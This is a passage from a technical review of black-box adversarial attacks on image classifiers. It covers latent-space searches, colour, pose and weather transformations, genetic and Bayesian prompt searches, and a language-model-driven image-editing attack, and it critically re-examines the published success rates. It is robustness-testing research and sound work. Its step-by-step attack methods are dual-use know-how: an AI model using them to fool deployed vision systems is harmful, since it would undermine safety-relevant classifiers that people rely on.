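| Success rate with refinement | 5.4% | 30.7% | 72.4% | 93.7% |

The attack almost never works at its starting strength of 0.3. For most images it has to increase the noise, so in practice it moves from fine to coarse, and the argument for going from coarse to fine explains little of its success. The high success rate also depends on accepting strengths of 0.5 to 0.6, where the generator replaces much of the photograph's detail and is more likely to change what the image shows.

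### Following the decision boundary in the latent

Latent-HSJA runs the decision-based attack HopSkipJump in the latent space of an image generator. Na, Ji and Kim (2022) developed it for face recognition in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, using a version of StyleGAN2. The attacker starts with two photographs, one of the source person and one of the target, whom the victim should recognise instead. An encoder converts each photograph into a latent of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The attack then moves from the target's latent towards the source's, as HopSkipJump does with pixels, and accepts only latents whose images the victim still classifies as the target.

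Every result therefore fools the victim, and the queries serve to make the picture look more like the source. The table shows LPIPS, where lower means more similar, for a victim that recognises 307 people:

| Queries | HopSkipJump on pixels | Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search is better with small query budgets, but the pixel search eventually overtakes it. The comparison also favors Latent-HSJA, because Na and colleagues measured its distance from the generator's reconstruction of the source face, which leaves out any difference between the reconstruction and the real photograph. They acknowledge that the result is sometimes unusable even when the two latents are very close.

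Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to Stable Diffusion and tested it on ResNet-50. More queries made the attack weaker:

| Queries | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
| 1,440 | 41.8% | 64.4 |
| 3,600 | 41.3% | 61.6 |
| 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |

The extra queries bring the picture closer to the original photograph, and the closest misclassified picture lies right on the decision boundary. Saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels, which is often enough to restore the correct label. If rounding is equally likely to push a picture to either side of the boundary, about half of the photographs that the victim originally classified correctly should regain their label. With an original accuracy near 90%, accuracy after rounding would be about 45%, which matches the result at 7,200 queries.

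An attacker could avoid this by rounding each candidate before submitting it, so that the search keeps only images that still work after rounding. Attacks on services that accept image files do this automatically. The pixel version of HopSkipJump can also survive rounding, since Wang and Cullina counted only saved images and found that it succeeded on 92% with 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their attack beats Latent-HSJA even with a tenth of the queries, but the extra queries gave Latent-HSJA no advantage in this test, and Chen and colleagues' attack also had access to scores.

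A later attack tries to remove the reconstruction error. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search the latent of an autoencoder but add only the decoded difference to the original photograph:

$$x'=x+G(z)-G(z_s),$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $z_s$ the photograph's latent and $z$ the changed one. Details that the autoencoder fails to reproduce are missing from both decoded pictures, so they largely cancel and the photograph keeps its own. After 5,000 queries, LPIPS was below 0.01.

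Khine and colleagues also argue that differences between two decoded pictures can cover up to twice as many dimensions as the latent has. That would require both latents to vary, but $z_s$ is fixed for a given photograph, so the attack still searches no more dimensions than the latent has. The attack also looks for the smallest change that will fool the victim, and a change with an LPIPS below 0.01 is too small to add fog.

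## Finding a transformation that works when none is known in advance

The latent searches above let the image generator determine the kind of change. Testers often want to choose it themselves, because knowing that a classifier fails in fog is more useful than having a list of misleading latent values. But the kind of change that works may differ between images. A classifier may recognise the alligator in one photograph in any amount of fog but misclassify it when its skin looks like wet leather, and the opposite may be true for another photograph. The attacker therefore has to find a family of transformations, such as weather, colour or material, that works on each image, and then the right transformation within that family.

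### A simple model of hit rates

Suppose each attempt from one family fools the victim with probability $p$, the hit rate, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The attacker then needs $1/p$ queries on average, and the chance of success within $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take an invented photograph for which fog has a hit rate of 0.02, colour 0.05 and material 0.30:

| Strategy | Average queries | Success within 21 queries |
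|---|---|---|
| Fog only | 50 | 35% |
| Colour only | 20 | 66% |
| Material only | 3.3 | 99.9% |
| All three in turn | 8.6 | 95% |

A round of one attempt from each family fails with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.65, so the attacker needs 2.9 rounds on average, or about 9 queries. (Stopping in the middle of a round saves a little. The average is then 8.4 with fog first and 6.8 with material first.)

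An attacker who takes turns among $k$ families needs, on average, at most $k$ times as many queries as one who knows the best family from the start. Committing to one family has no such limit, because its hit rate may be zero. With 30 families, though, taking turns could use 100 queries on average even if the best family had a hit rate of 0.30, so the attacker needs a way to drop the poor ones early.

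Decision-based access hardly helps the attacker find a transformation that works, because the attacker can only count how often each family of transformations has failed. With the margin score, the attacker can also drop families that barely raise the score.

### Colour

Most early attacks fixed one family of transformations in advance. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the first colour attack of this kind, according to Yuan and colleagues. The attack represents each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness. It adds one random amount to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves brightness unchanged to preserve shapes. It repeats this until the victim classifier's label changes or 1,000 attempts have failed. The range for the saturation change starts at zero and widens with each attempt, so that garish or nearly grey images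 come last.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the images were misclassified on the first attempt. About 6% of the images that VGG-16 had classified correctly were still classified correctly on all 1,000 attempts, so their hit rate for colour must be close to zero. If every image had a hit rate of 0.14, 20 attempts would have succeeded on 95% of them and 1,000 would have succeeded on all.

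Shifting every colour by the same amount can give people green skin. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first divides the photograph into regions. It leaves people unchanged, keeps vegetation, sky and water within natural-looking colour ranges, and lets everything else take any colour. It then draws random colours within these rules, allowing larger changes with each attempt. On ImageNet photographs, it fooled ResNet-50 91.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for Hosseini and Poovendran's method and 94.8% for a version of ColorFool without the rules.

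Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran the attack 500 times on each of 13 photographs. Some photographs fooled ResNet-50 in every run, usually after few attempts, and most runs on a given photograph ended with the same wrong label. This suggests that the hit rate depends on both the photograph and the family.

### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. They compared random attempts with gradient steps and with a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 combinations. The table gives the classifiers' remaining accuracy:

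| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random attempts did much better than 200 gradient steps, even though the gradient requires full access to the classifier. The classifier's loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient leads only to the nearest one. An attacker who follows the margin score in small steps could get stuck in the same way. With only three numbers to search, trying widely separated values is better.

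These results also test the hit-rate model. On ImageNet, one random transformation fooled the classifier on about 16.5% of the photographs it had classified correctly, assuming that the ones it had misclassified stayed misclassified. If every photograph had that same hit rate, ten attempts would fool the classifier on 84% of them. Ten attempts actually fooled it on 37%, and it classified 41% correctly under every transformation in the grid.

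The model fails here because it uses an average. When hit rates $p_i$ differ between images,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(1-p_i)^n\ \ge\ (1-\bar p)^n,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\bar p$ their average hit rate. The left side is the share of images that withstand $n$ attempts, and the right side is the simple model's prediction. The easy images fall first, so later attempts go mostly to images with low hit rates. At that point, changing the family is likely to help more than continuing with it.

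Engstrom and colleagues' results are consistent with this. ImageNet accuracy was 60.4% under shifts alone, 45.0% under rotations alone and 31.4% under the full grid of both. The full grid may have lowered accuracy more partly because it tries 775 combinations rather than 25 shifts or 31 rotations.

### Object pose

Rotating a photograph turns the object only within the image plane. To turn it in three dimensions, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a 3D renderer and 30 digital models of vehicles and street objects. They chose each object's 3D position and rotation at random, rendered it on a plain background and gave the image to Inception-v3. The classifier recognised 83.2% of ordinary views, but only 3.09% of random poses for the median object.

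A hit rate near 97% may not make search unnecessary, because the random poses include objects upside down and far from the camera, and people might not recognise all of them either. Alcorn and colleagues claim only that many of the failures are recognisable. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier recognised was typically enough to cause a mistake, which is better evidence of a weakness than failures on random poses.

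They also searched for poses that would produce one particular wrong label, starting each search from the best of 300 random poses. Trying more random poses produced that label in 78% of trials, and following gradients estimated from the classifier's scores produced it in 92%. The higher rate doesn't show that gradients save queries, because each gradient step took 18 queries, one above and one below the current value of each of the nine numbers that described the pose. That adds up to 1,800 queries over 100 steps, while random search tried one pose per step.

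AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but it also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The high transfer rate is therefore almost no evidence that the two classifiers share weaknesses.

### Weather

Attacks that use weather differ mainly in how they search. *fakeWeather* (2022) describes fixed masks that imitate rain, snow and hail on a camera lens. The attacker designs them from photographs of real weather without using the victim's output, so the method cannot adapt when a mask fails to fool the classifier. The attack in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the settings of simulated rain. If the victim is hidden, the attacker would have to get that gradient from a surrogate. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) use a generative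 model to produce images of fog and similar conditions, then test self-driving vehicles' steering systems on them.

### A genetic search over prompts

A text prompt can combine several of these families, for example by asking for fog, an unusual colour and a view from above. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) search over such prompts and use Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to turn them into images. Each prompt names an animal and has seven slots, for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather slot has eight possible words, including "sunny" and "humid". GPT-4, a language model, can write similar lists for other classes.

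The search imitates natural selection:

1. It fills the slots at random to make 20 prompts for an animal.
2. Midjourney generates pictures from each prompt, and the victim classifies them.
3. Each prompt receives a fitness score, based on how often its pictures fooled the victim and how well they match the animal's name.
4. Pairs of prompts produce new ones that take each word from one parent or the other. Fitter prompts are more likely to become parents.
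5. Each word has a 1% chance of changing to another from the same slot.
6. The search chooses which prompts survive, again favouring the fitter ones, and returns to the second step. It stops after eight generations or once the success rate is high enough.

The fitness of a prompt $P$ is

$$\text{fitness}(P)=A(P)+0.1\,C(P),$$

where $A(P)$ is the share of its pictures that the victim misclassifies. $C(P)$ is a similarity score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, here "a photo of a cat" or the equivalent. It discourages prompts whose pictures fool the victim only because the cat has disappeared. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small weight, since a difference of 0.1 in similarity counts no more than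 one percentage point of success.

To save queries, the search also shrinks its word lists. In each generation, it picks two words at random from the least fit prompt and removes them from the lists. This can discard a good word that happened to be in a bad prompt, but it reduced the queries needed to pass a 70% success rate from 201 to 127.

These queries go to the image generator, which costs far more per picture than the victim classifier. Zhu and colleagues give a price of $0.12 per picture for DALL·E 3, another generator, so 127 pictures would cost about $15. Classifying them would cost about 30 cents at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. The victim may have received more than 127 pictures, because Midjourney generated several from each prompt in the reported tests.

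### Which gains come from the victim's answers

Zhu and colleagues compared the search with prompts that ignore the victim's answers. One of these comparisons, combinatorial testing, is a standard way to stress-test software. It chooses prompts in advance so that they cover combinations of words systematically. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified by ResNet-101, first as trained on ImageNet and then after further training on the ten animals:

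| Prompts | ImageNet training | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Animal's name only | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

Systematic coverage was hardly better than random words, so nearly all of the improvement comes from adapting to the victim. But an attacker who wants only one misleading picture may not need the genetic search. For the ImageNet version, random words had a hit rate of 76.5% for dogs and 3.0% for chickens, so an attacker would need an average of 1.3 attempts for a dog and 33 for a chicken. The genetic search is more useful to a tester who wants prompts that reliably fool the classifier, or who wants to know which words cause the failures.

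Zhu and colleagues looked for such words in the most successful prompts, using 198 misleading pictures made from them. "Foggy" appeared in the prompts for 46.3% of the pictures and "humid" for 35.5%. Each of the eight weather words would appear in 12.5% by chance. "Green", "stretching" and "wearing clothes" were also common. Frequency alone is weak evidence that a word has an effect, because a genetic search copies words together. If "humid" started out in the same prompt as "green", it could spread alongside "green" without having any effect itself.

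Two further tests support the finding. ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9% of 48 new pictures made with the frequent words, compared with 29.3% for random words. Zhu and colleagues then searched Google for photographs matching descriptions such as a horse on a foggy day. The classifier misclassified 42.0% of 50 photographs, compared with 14.0% for random descriptions, so the words seem to matter outside generated pictures too. But both tests pooled several words, so neither measures the effect of fog by itself.

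Unlike the Adversarial Scenario Attack, the method makes new pictures and can't edit a given photograph. It finds words that mislead the victim about cats in general, not a change that would work on a particular cat. Its labels are correct only if the generator follows the prompt. Pictures made against ResNet-101 fooled 11 other classifiers 86% to 92% of the time. This could mean the classifiers share a weakness, or that some of the pictures don't show a clear example of the animal.

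### Bayesian search over prompts

*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also searches over prompts, but to mislead the image generator. The search looks for words that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce, say, a dog when the rest of the prompt asks for a mountain. It uses a classifier, ResNet-18, only to check whether the attempt worked.

Maus and colleagues' prompts add four tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Zhu and colleagues' seven slots would allow about two million if each offered eight words. To make the search manageable, Maus and colleagues represent each token by 768 numbers, search the resulting 3,072-dimensional space, and replace each point they try with the nearest real tokens.

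The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick out untested prompts that are likely to score well or whose predicted scores are uncertain. The version used here, TuRBO, searches only a box around the best prompt found so far. It doubles the sides of the box after a run of improvements and halves them after a run of failures.

TuRBO tried up to 5,000 prompts per class and, for 18.5% of 400 ImageNet classes, found prompts whose pictures ResNet-18 mostly assigned to the chosen class. Square Attack, adapted to the same space, succeeded for 1.5%. When the added tokens had to override an existing prompt, with a budget of 10,000 prompts, TuRBO's success rate was 25.0% and Square Attack's was 0%.

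An attacker could use the same optimiser against a classifier by rewarding pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The search would then need something like Zhu and colleagues' CLIP term, since the easiest way to stop a classifier from outputting "mountain" is to generate a dog. The prompts would also be of little use to a tester. One that turned a mountain into dogs began with "turbo lhaff√", which doesn't describe any condition in which a photo might be taken.

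## Searching over editing instructions with a language model

Song, Go and Jung's Adversarial Scenario Attack also searches over language, but it replaces fixed word lists with a language model that takes the given photograph as input and writes editing instructions. An image editor carries out these instructions, and the attack stops after 100 queries per image.

The language model is Gemma 4 E4B, a small model designed to run on a user's own device. The editor is FLUX.2 [klein] 9B-KV. Its speed matters because every query needs a newly edited image. According to the description of SceneWorks' *flux2-klein-9b-kv-mlx*, a repackaged version of the editor, it is fast because it processes the source photograph only once, at the first denoising step, and reuses the result afterwards.

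The search covers three families of edits: background, weather and atmosphere, and material and colour. In each round, the language model receives the photograph, its true class and a record of earlier attempts, and writes one instruction per family. The instructions should read like ordinary requests to an image editor. They must not name another class, replace the object or add unnatural damage to the picture.

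### Two rounds on the alligator photograph

Here is an invented run on the alligator photograph, which starts with a margin score of −0.50:

| Query | Instruction | Margin score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace the riverbank with a concrete boat ramp | −0.31 | loses |
| 2 | Add morning fog | −0.06 | wins |
| 3 | Make the skin look like wet leather | −0.22 | loses |
| 4 | Fog and wet leather | −0.11 | dropped |
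| 5 | Fog and boat ramp | −0.02 | kept |
| 6 | Replace the riverbank with a reed bed | −0.25 | loses |
| 7 | Add thick fog that hides the far bank | −0.04 | wins |
| 8 | Coat the skin in pale, dried mud | −0.12 | loses |
| 9 | Thick fog and boat ramp | +0.05 | misclassified |

The first three queries test the proposals separately, and fog comes closest to fooling the victim. The attack then tries combinations, in a step that Song, Go and Jung call the Greedy Explorer. It starts with the best instruction and joins the others to it with "and", one at a time in order of their scores, keeping each addition only if the score rises. Adding wet leather lowers the score, so the attack drops it. Adding the boat ramp raises the score to −0.02, although it scored worst on its own.

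Before the second round, the algorithm adds the three proposals and their scores to the record. The language model then has to write a more specific version of the winner and avoid whatever the losers had in common, but it still proposes one edit from each family. In the published algorithm, the record doesn't include the scores of combinations, so the language model isn't told, for example, that fog worked better with a boat ramp.

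The combination of fog and boat ramp carries over to the second round. It still has the highest score after query 8, so the attack adds the new proposals to it, again starting with the best. A combination can contain only one instruction from each family, so thick fog replaces the earlier fog, and the score is now above zero.

Before returning the image, the attack uses the language model to check that the edit is plausible and that the image still shows the original object. If the image fails, the attack records the model's reason and continues searching. Such checks may be unreliable, since *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark, reports that no vision-language model it tested could assess edits effectively.

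The language model always chooses its most likely next word, and the editor uses the same random seed every time, so only the record changes between rounds. Without the record, the language model would propose the same three edits in every round.

### Counting the queries

The first round takes at most five queries, three for the proposals and two for combinations. Later rounds take six to eight. If the combination from the previous round still has the highest score, the attack tests three proposals and adds each of them to it, which makes six. If one of the new proposals scores higher, the attack starts from that proposal instead. It then tries adding the two other proposals and each instruction in the old combination, of which there may be one, two or three. (This count assumes that the attack remembers the old combination's score and doesn't spend a query measuring it again.)

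The second round therefore ends after 11 to 13 queries and the third after 17 to 21. The budget of 100 queries runs out between the 13th and 17th rounds. Song, Go and Jung also set a limit of 50 rounds, but the search can never reach it.

They tested the attack on the ImageNet-compatible set, with these results:

| Victim | Type | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 94.1% | 9.1 |
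| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| ViM-S | state-space | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| MambaVision-B | state-space | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | trained against noise | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3 | trained against noise | 97.7% | 6.1 |

State-space models process an image as a sequence of patches and carry a running summary from one patch to the next.

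The set has 1,000 photographs, but the success rates for ResNet-50 correspond to whole numbers of photographs only if the total is 932. The same total fits the rates of the four other attacks tested on ResNet-50. The totals are 978 for ConvNeXt and 957 for Swin-B. Song, Go and Jung therefore probably left out the photographs that each victim had misclassified before any editing, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rates.

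All eight averages fall within the second or third round. A few long searches can raise an average considerably, so the typical success probably comes earlier. The search therefore has little time to learn. The victim's scores can't contribute to a success in the first three queries, because the language model hasn't received any yet. In the rest of the first round, the scores affect only which proposals the attack combines.

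### Could blind guessing do as well?

The fast successes could mean that the search is efficient, or that almost any substantial edit has a good chance of fooling the victim. If every edit of every photograph were equally likely to fool ResNet-50, the average of 9.1 queries would imply a success rate of 1/9.1, or 11%, and the chance of 100 failures in a row would be less than one in 100,000. But the attack failed on 55 of the 932 photographs, so some photographs must be much harder than others. A few of the 55 may have failed only because Song, Go and Jung don't count an edit as a success if its instruction named the wrong class that the victim then predicted.

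Differences between photographs could also explain the result without any learning. Suppose that the attack ignored the scores, and that each photograph had its own fixed hit rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters $a=0.7$ and $b=1.9$. The share of photographs on which $n$ attempts all fail would be

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}.$$

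This gives a success rate of 94.2% within 100 queries and an average of 9.2 queries per success, almost exactly the published figures. The average hit rate would be 27%. Half the photographs would fool the victim within three queries and 61% within five.

Blind guessing could produce both a high success rate and a low average, so they aren't evidence of learning. The match doesn't show that the search is useless, though, because two adjustable parameters can easily fit two numbers. The number of successes at each query would be a better test. In this model, another six blind guesses would succeed on about 36% of the photographs that survived the first round, so a search that learns from that round should succeed on more.

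### How often edits fail a classifier without feedback

Is a hit rate of 27% realistic for edits chosen without the victim's answers? Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, tested classifiers on such edits. Their method has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as turning a photo into a painting.
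3. A filter rejects captions that change the true class.
4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, and a further check removes poor edits.

The language model was LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues had trained further on about 600 caption changes written by GPT-3.5. The victim's answers played no part in choosing the edits. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes:

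| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Regenerated without a change | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| One random word changed | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% |
| Language model's edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% |

The language model's edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.8 points, or about 7% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, which is far below 27%. If edits in the Adversarial Scenario Attack also succeeded about 7% of the time, the search would have to contribute a good deal for the attack to succeed as often as it does in the first two rounds.

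But the two kinds of edit are hard to compare. Prabhu and colleagues tried to keep everything outside the changed element the same, and they used an older editor that didn't always make the requested change. Human raters gave background edits only 3.3 out of 5 for following the instruction, partly because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. Background edits still had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence. An editor that reliably replaces the whole background could have a much higher hit rate.

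With random words, Zhu and colleagues got an error rate of 36.5%, which is above 27%, but their pictures were new and could combine fog with a green cat in glasses. The hit rate of a single FLUX.2 edit could be anywhere between these results. Song, Go and Jung could measure it from their existing runs by counting how many first proposals fooled the victim.

The regenerated images in Prabhu and colleagues' test are a useful control because they separate the effect of the new caption from that of the image generator. The Adversarial Scenario Attack needs a similar control. Its photographs are at most 299 pixels wide and the editor works at 1,024 by 1,024, so every edit also enlarges the photograph, regenerates it and shrinks it again. Instructing the editor to change nothing would show whether this resizing and regeneration alone affects the margin score.

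### What guidance and composition add

Song, Go and Jung tested two reduced versions of the attack. The first removes composition, so each proposal has to succeed alone. The second also removes the structured guidance for writing instructions and the feedback about which proposals won and lost. Restoring guidance and feedback to the second version raised its success rate substantially, and restoring composition raised it further while reducing the number of victim queries and language-model calls.

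These tests don't separate the effect of guidance from that of feedback, and only feedback depends on the victim. Better instructions can help an attack even without feedback. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, changing a random word lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point, while the language model's edits lowered it by 5.8 points. ConvNeXt did slightly better than usual on the random changes but lost 4.2 points on the language model's edits. Better instructions alone could also explain the gain that Song, Go and Jung attribute to scenario generation.

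One could measure how much the feedback helps by running the attack with the same guidance but removing the scores from the record of earlier instructions. The instructions would have to stay in the record, or the language model would repeat its first proposals. If the success rate hardly changed, the attack would be closer to trying a good list of edits than to searching.

Feedback can help a search a great deal if there is enough of it. Zhu and colleagues' genetic search caused more than twice the error rate of prompts built from random words in the same lists. But their search ran for up to eight generations and pooled results from several pictures per prompt, whereas the Adversarial Scenario Attack usually succeeds after at most two rounds of feedback on individual images.

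Composition may also work simply because it makes larger changes, which are more likely to mislead a classifier. A picture with fog, a boat ramp and mud on the alligator's skin differs more from the original than one with fog alone. The Greedy Explorer adds changes and checks whether each one helps. Comparing it with a version that joins all three proposals every time, without checking, would show how much the scores contribute. That version would need only one query per round.

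The check may help because the wrong combination can make an image easier to classify, as wet leather did in the invented example, and a search that always used all three edits couldn't drop the harmful one. But a higher score doesn't prove that the added instruction was responsible. A change in wording can also lead the editor to draw the alligator slightly differently, and the Greedy Explorer will keep the combination if that raises the score. The reason for the higher score doesn't matter for the photograph under attack, but it does when someone uses the same instruction on another photograph.

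### Reusing instructions on unseen photographs

Song, Go and Jung tested whether the instructions work on other photographs of the same class. They took instructions found against Swin-B, ConvNeXt and ViM-S and applied them unchanged to 50 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 430 classes, or 21,500 photographs in all. They then measured how often 11 classifiers misclassified the edited images. The table gives the average error rates:

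| Instructions found against | No guidance, feedback or composition | No composition | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 31.1% | 35.3% | 43.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 31.3% | 37.4% | 43.8% |
| ViM-S | 26.7% | 35.5% | 41.8% |

The full attack's instructions caused more errors than those of either reduced version on all 11 classifiers. Composition accounts for 6 to 8 points of the increase, and guidance and feedback together for 4 to 9.

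Most instructions are much less effective on new photographs than on the ones they came from. The attack fooled Swin-B on 89.3% of the original photographs, but when Song, Go and Jung reused the successful instructions on new ones, Swin-B's error rate was 36.7%. An instruction that exploits the pose or lighting in one photograph of an alligator may not work on another.

Even the 36.7% may include ordinary mistakes. Song, Go and Jung don't say whether they excluded photographs that a classifier misclassified before editing. They divide by all 21,500, which suggests that they didn't. Prabhu and colleagues' results give an idea of how many such mistakes to expect. The table compares them with the error rates for instructions found against Swin-B:

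| Victim | Unedited, 15 classes | Reduced attack, 430 classes | Full attack, 430 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.1% | 33.4% | 49.5% |
| ViT-B | 14.6% | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 14.6% | 25.1% | 33.8% |

The reduced attack here omits guidance, feedback and composition. The unedited rates are only a rough guide, because Prabhu and colleagues used 15 classes for which ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on context, and their versions of the classifiers may differ from those Song, Go and Jung used.

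If the unedited error rates apply to all 430 classes and the misclassified photographs stay misclassified, the full attack's instructions add 19 to 29 percentage points to the error rate, and the reduced attack's add 11 to 13. The effect of reusing instructions is then considerably smaller than the headline figures. But the full attack's relative advantage is larger, since its instructions cause roughly twice as many additional errors.

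That advantage may partly reflect the number of classes for which each attack found an instruction. If an attack found none for a class, Song, Go and Jung counted all 50 photographs of that class as failures of the attack. If the full attack had found instructions for 97% of classes and the reduced attack for 70%, their error rates against Swin-B within the classes each covered would have been 45% and 44%. The instructions would then be about equally good, but the full attack would have found more of them. Error rates for only the classes that every version covered would show whether this happened.

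### Whether the instructions suit a particular victim

An instruction that exploits a weakness of one classifier should work better on that classifier than instructions found against others. The reuse tests show little sign of this:

| Instructions found against | Error rate of Swin-B | Error rate of ConvNeXt | Error rate of ViM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 36.7% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.9% | 34.6% | 40.8% |
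| ViM-S | 34.9% | 31.5% | 39.4% |

Instructions found against ConvNeXt work slightly better on Swin-B than those found against Swin-B itself. Instructions found against ViM-S are the weakest on all 11 classifiers, including ViM-S. For any one classifier, the error rate varies by at most 3.2 percentage points depending on which classifier the instructions were found against, whereas the error rates of different classifiers range from about 31% to 58%.

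Song, Go and Jung interpret the results as evidence of reusable vulnerabilities to natural transformations. The lack of adaptation to individual victims fits this interpretation if the classifiers share the same vulnerabilities, but it would also be expected if large edits make any photograph harder to classify. ViM-S took fewer queries to fool than Swin-B and ConvNeXt, so the search may have stopped at milder edits, which would be weaker against every classifier. Applying each instruction to photographs of a different class would help distinguish these explanations. If the instructions found for the alligator worked as well on teapots, they would reveal little about how classifiers recognise alligators.

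Zhu and colleagues similarly took words that had misled an animal classifier, such as "foggy", "stretching" and "wearing clothes", and used them to generate 120 pictures of people for a classifier that assigns people to racial groups. It misclassified 53.3% of these, compared with 25.0% of pictures made with random words. "Wearing clothes" can hardly mislead both classifiers for the same reason, since clothes are unusual on a horse but normal on a person. The other words in the prompts may explain the difference in error rates, or the pictures may have been harder to label.

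Whatever makes reuse work, a tester who has found an instruction on one alligator photograph can apply it to fifty others without another search. The tester can even use it against a classifier that accepts no trial queries, but then the first classifier serves as a surrogate, although the tester needs only its scores and not its gradients.

### Scores, labels and editors

The attack needs the victim's scores to choose a winner and decide which combinations to keep. If the victim returns only a label, an attacker could still try one proposal after another until the label changes. If blind guessing is almost as good as searching, this would take far fewer queries than the 1,000 or so per image that Wang and Cullina's editor used. Testing this would also help settle how much the search contributes.

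The attacker also has to know the photograph's true class, both to compute the margin score and to tell the language model what to preserve. A person can usually supply this label, but it has to match one of the victim classifier's classes. For example, "terrier" is too broad for an ImageNet classifier because ImageNet has many terrier classes.

The hardest requirement to meet is an editor that makes the requested change and leaves the object alone. If the editor changes the alligator's snout while adding fog, a tester could wrongly conclude that the classifier fails in fog. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes tests that edit photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and includes a check for the unintended changes such editors can introduce. The check marks the region the instruction should affect, aligns the edited picture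 with the original, and compares their colours and structure. A change of weather affects nearly the whole picture, so a check for the Adversarial Scenario Attack would have to focus on the alligator and allow for the fog in front of it.

Anyone can download the editor, but SceneWorks distributes its version under a non-commercial licence, so a company may need separate permission, or another editor, to test a product. Instructions found with one editor may not work as well with another. Zhu and colleagues found that prompts optimised with Midjourney fooled ResNet-101 on 93% of Midjourney's pictures but only 63% of DALL·E 3's. Prompts optimised with Stable Diffusion fooled it on 73% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 57% of Midjourney's.

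## Whether the image still looks natural and keeps its label

An unrestricted attack can succeed trivially if nobody checks that people would still give the image its original label. It can turn an alligator into a log, hide it in fog too thick for anyone to recognise it, or move it to the foot of a cliff, where "cliff" becomes a correct label. In all three cases, the classifier changes its label without making a mistake.

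Such images occur in practice. *AdvDiff* (2023) compares sample pictures from its diffusion-based attack with pictures from an attack that uses a GAN, an older type of image generator. Both attacks were meant to generate pictures of mushrooms that a classifier would mistake for another class, but the GAN-based attack was more likely to produce a picture that actually showed the other class.

### Photographs with more than one correct label

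Some photographs already contain a second object, so the attacker doesn't have to add one. Fazlija and colleagues give examples from ImageNet's validation set, including a teddy bear in a cradle and skis in front of an alp. All four objects are ImageNet classes, but each photograph has only one official label. A little fog over the skis might change the classifier's answer from "ski" to "alp", which is also right. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an earlier relabelling of the set to remove photographs with several ImageNet objects or none, leaving 39,394 of the 50,000.

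A newer relabelling suggests that the problem is larger. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ReImageNet, for which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object in the same 50,000 photographs. By this standard, 11.1% of the official labels are wrong, and a further 30% of the photographs show several labelled objects. In the earlier relabelling, 15.7% of the official labels are wrong, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of photographs.

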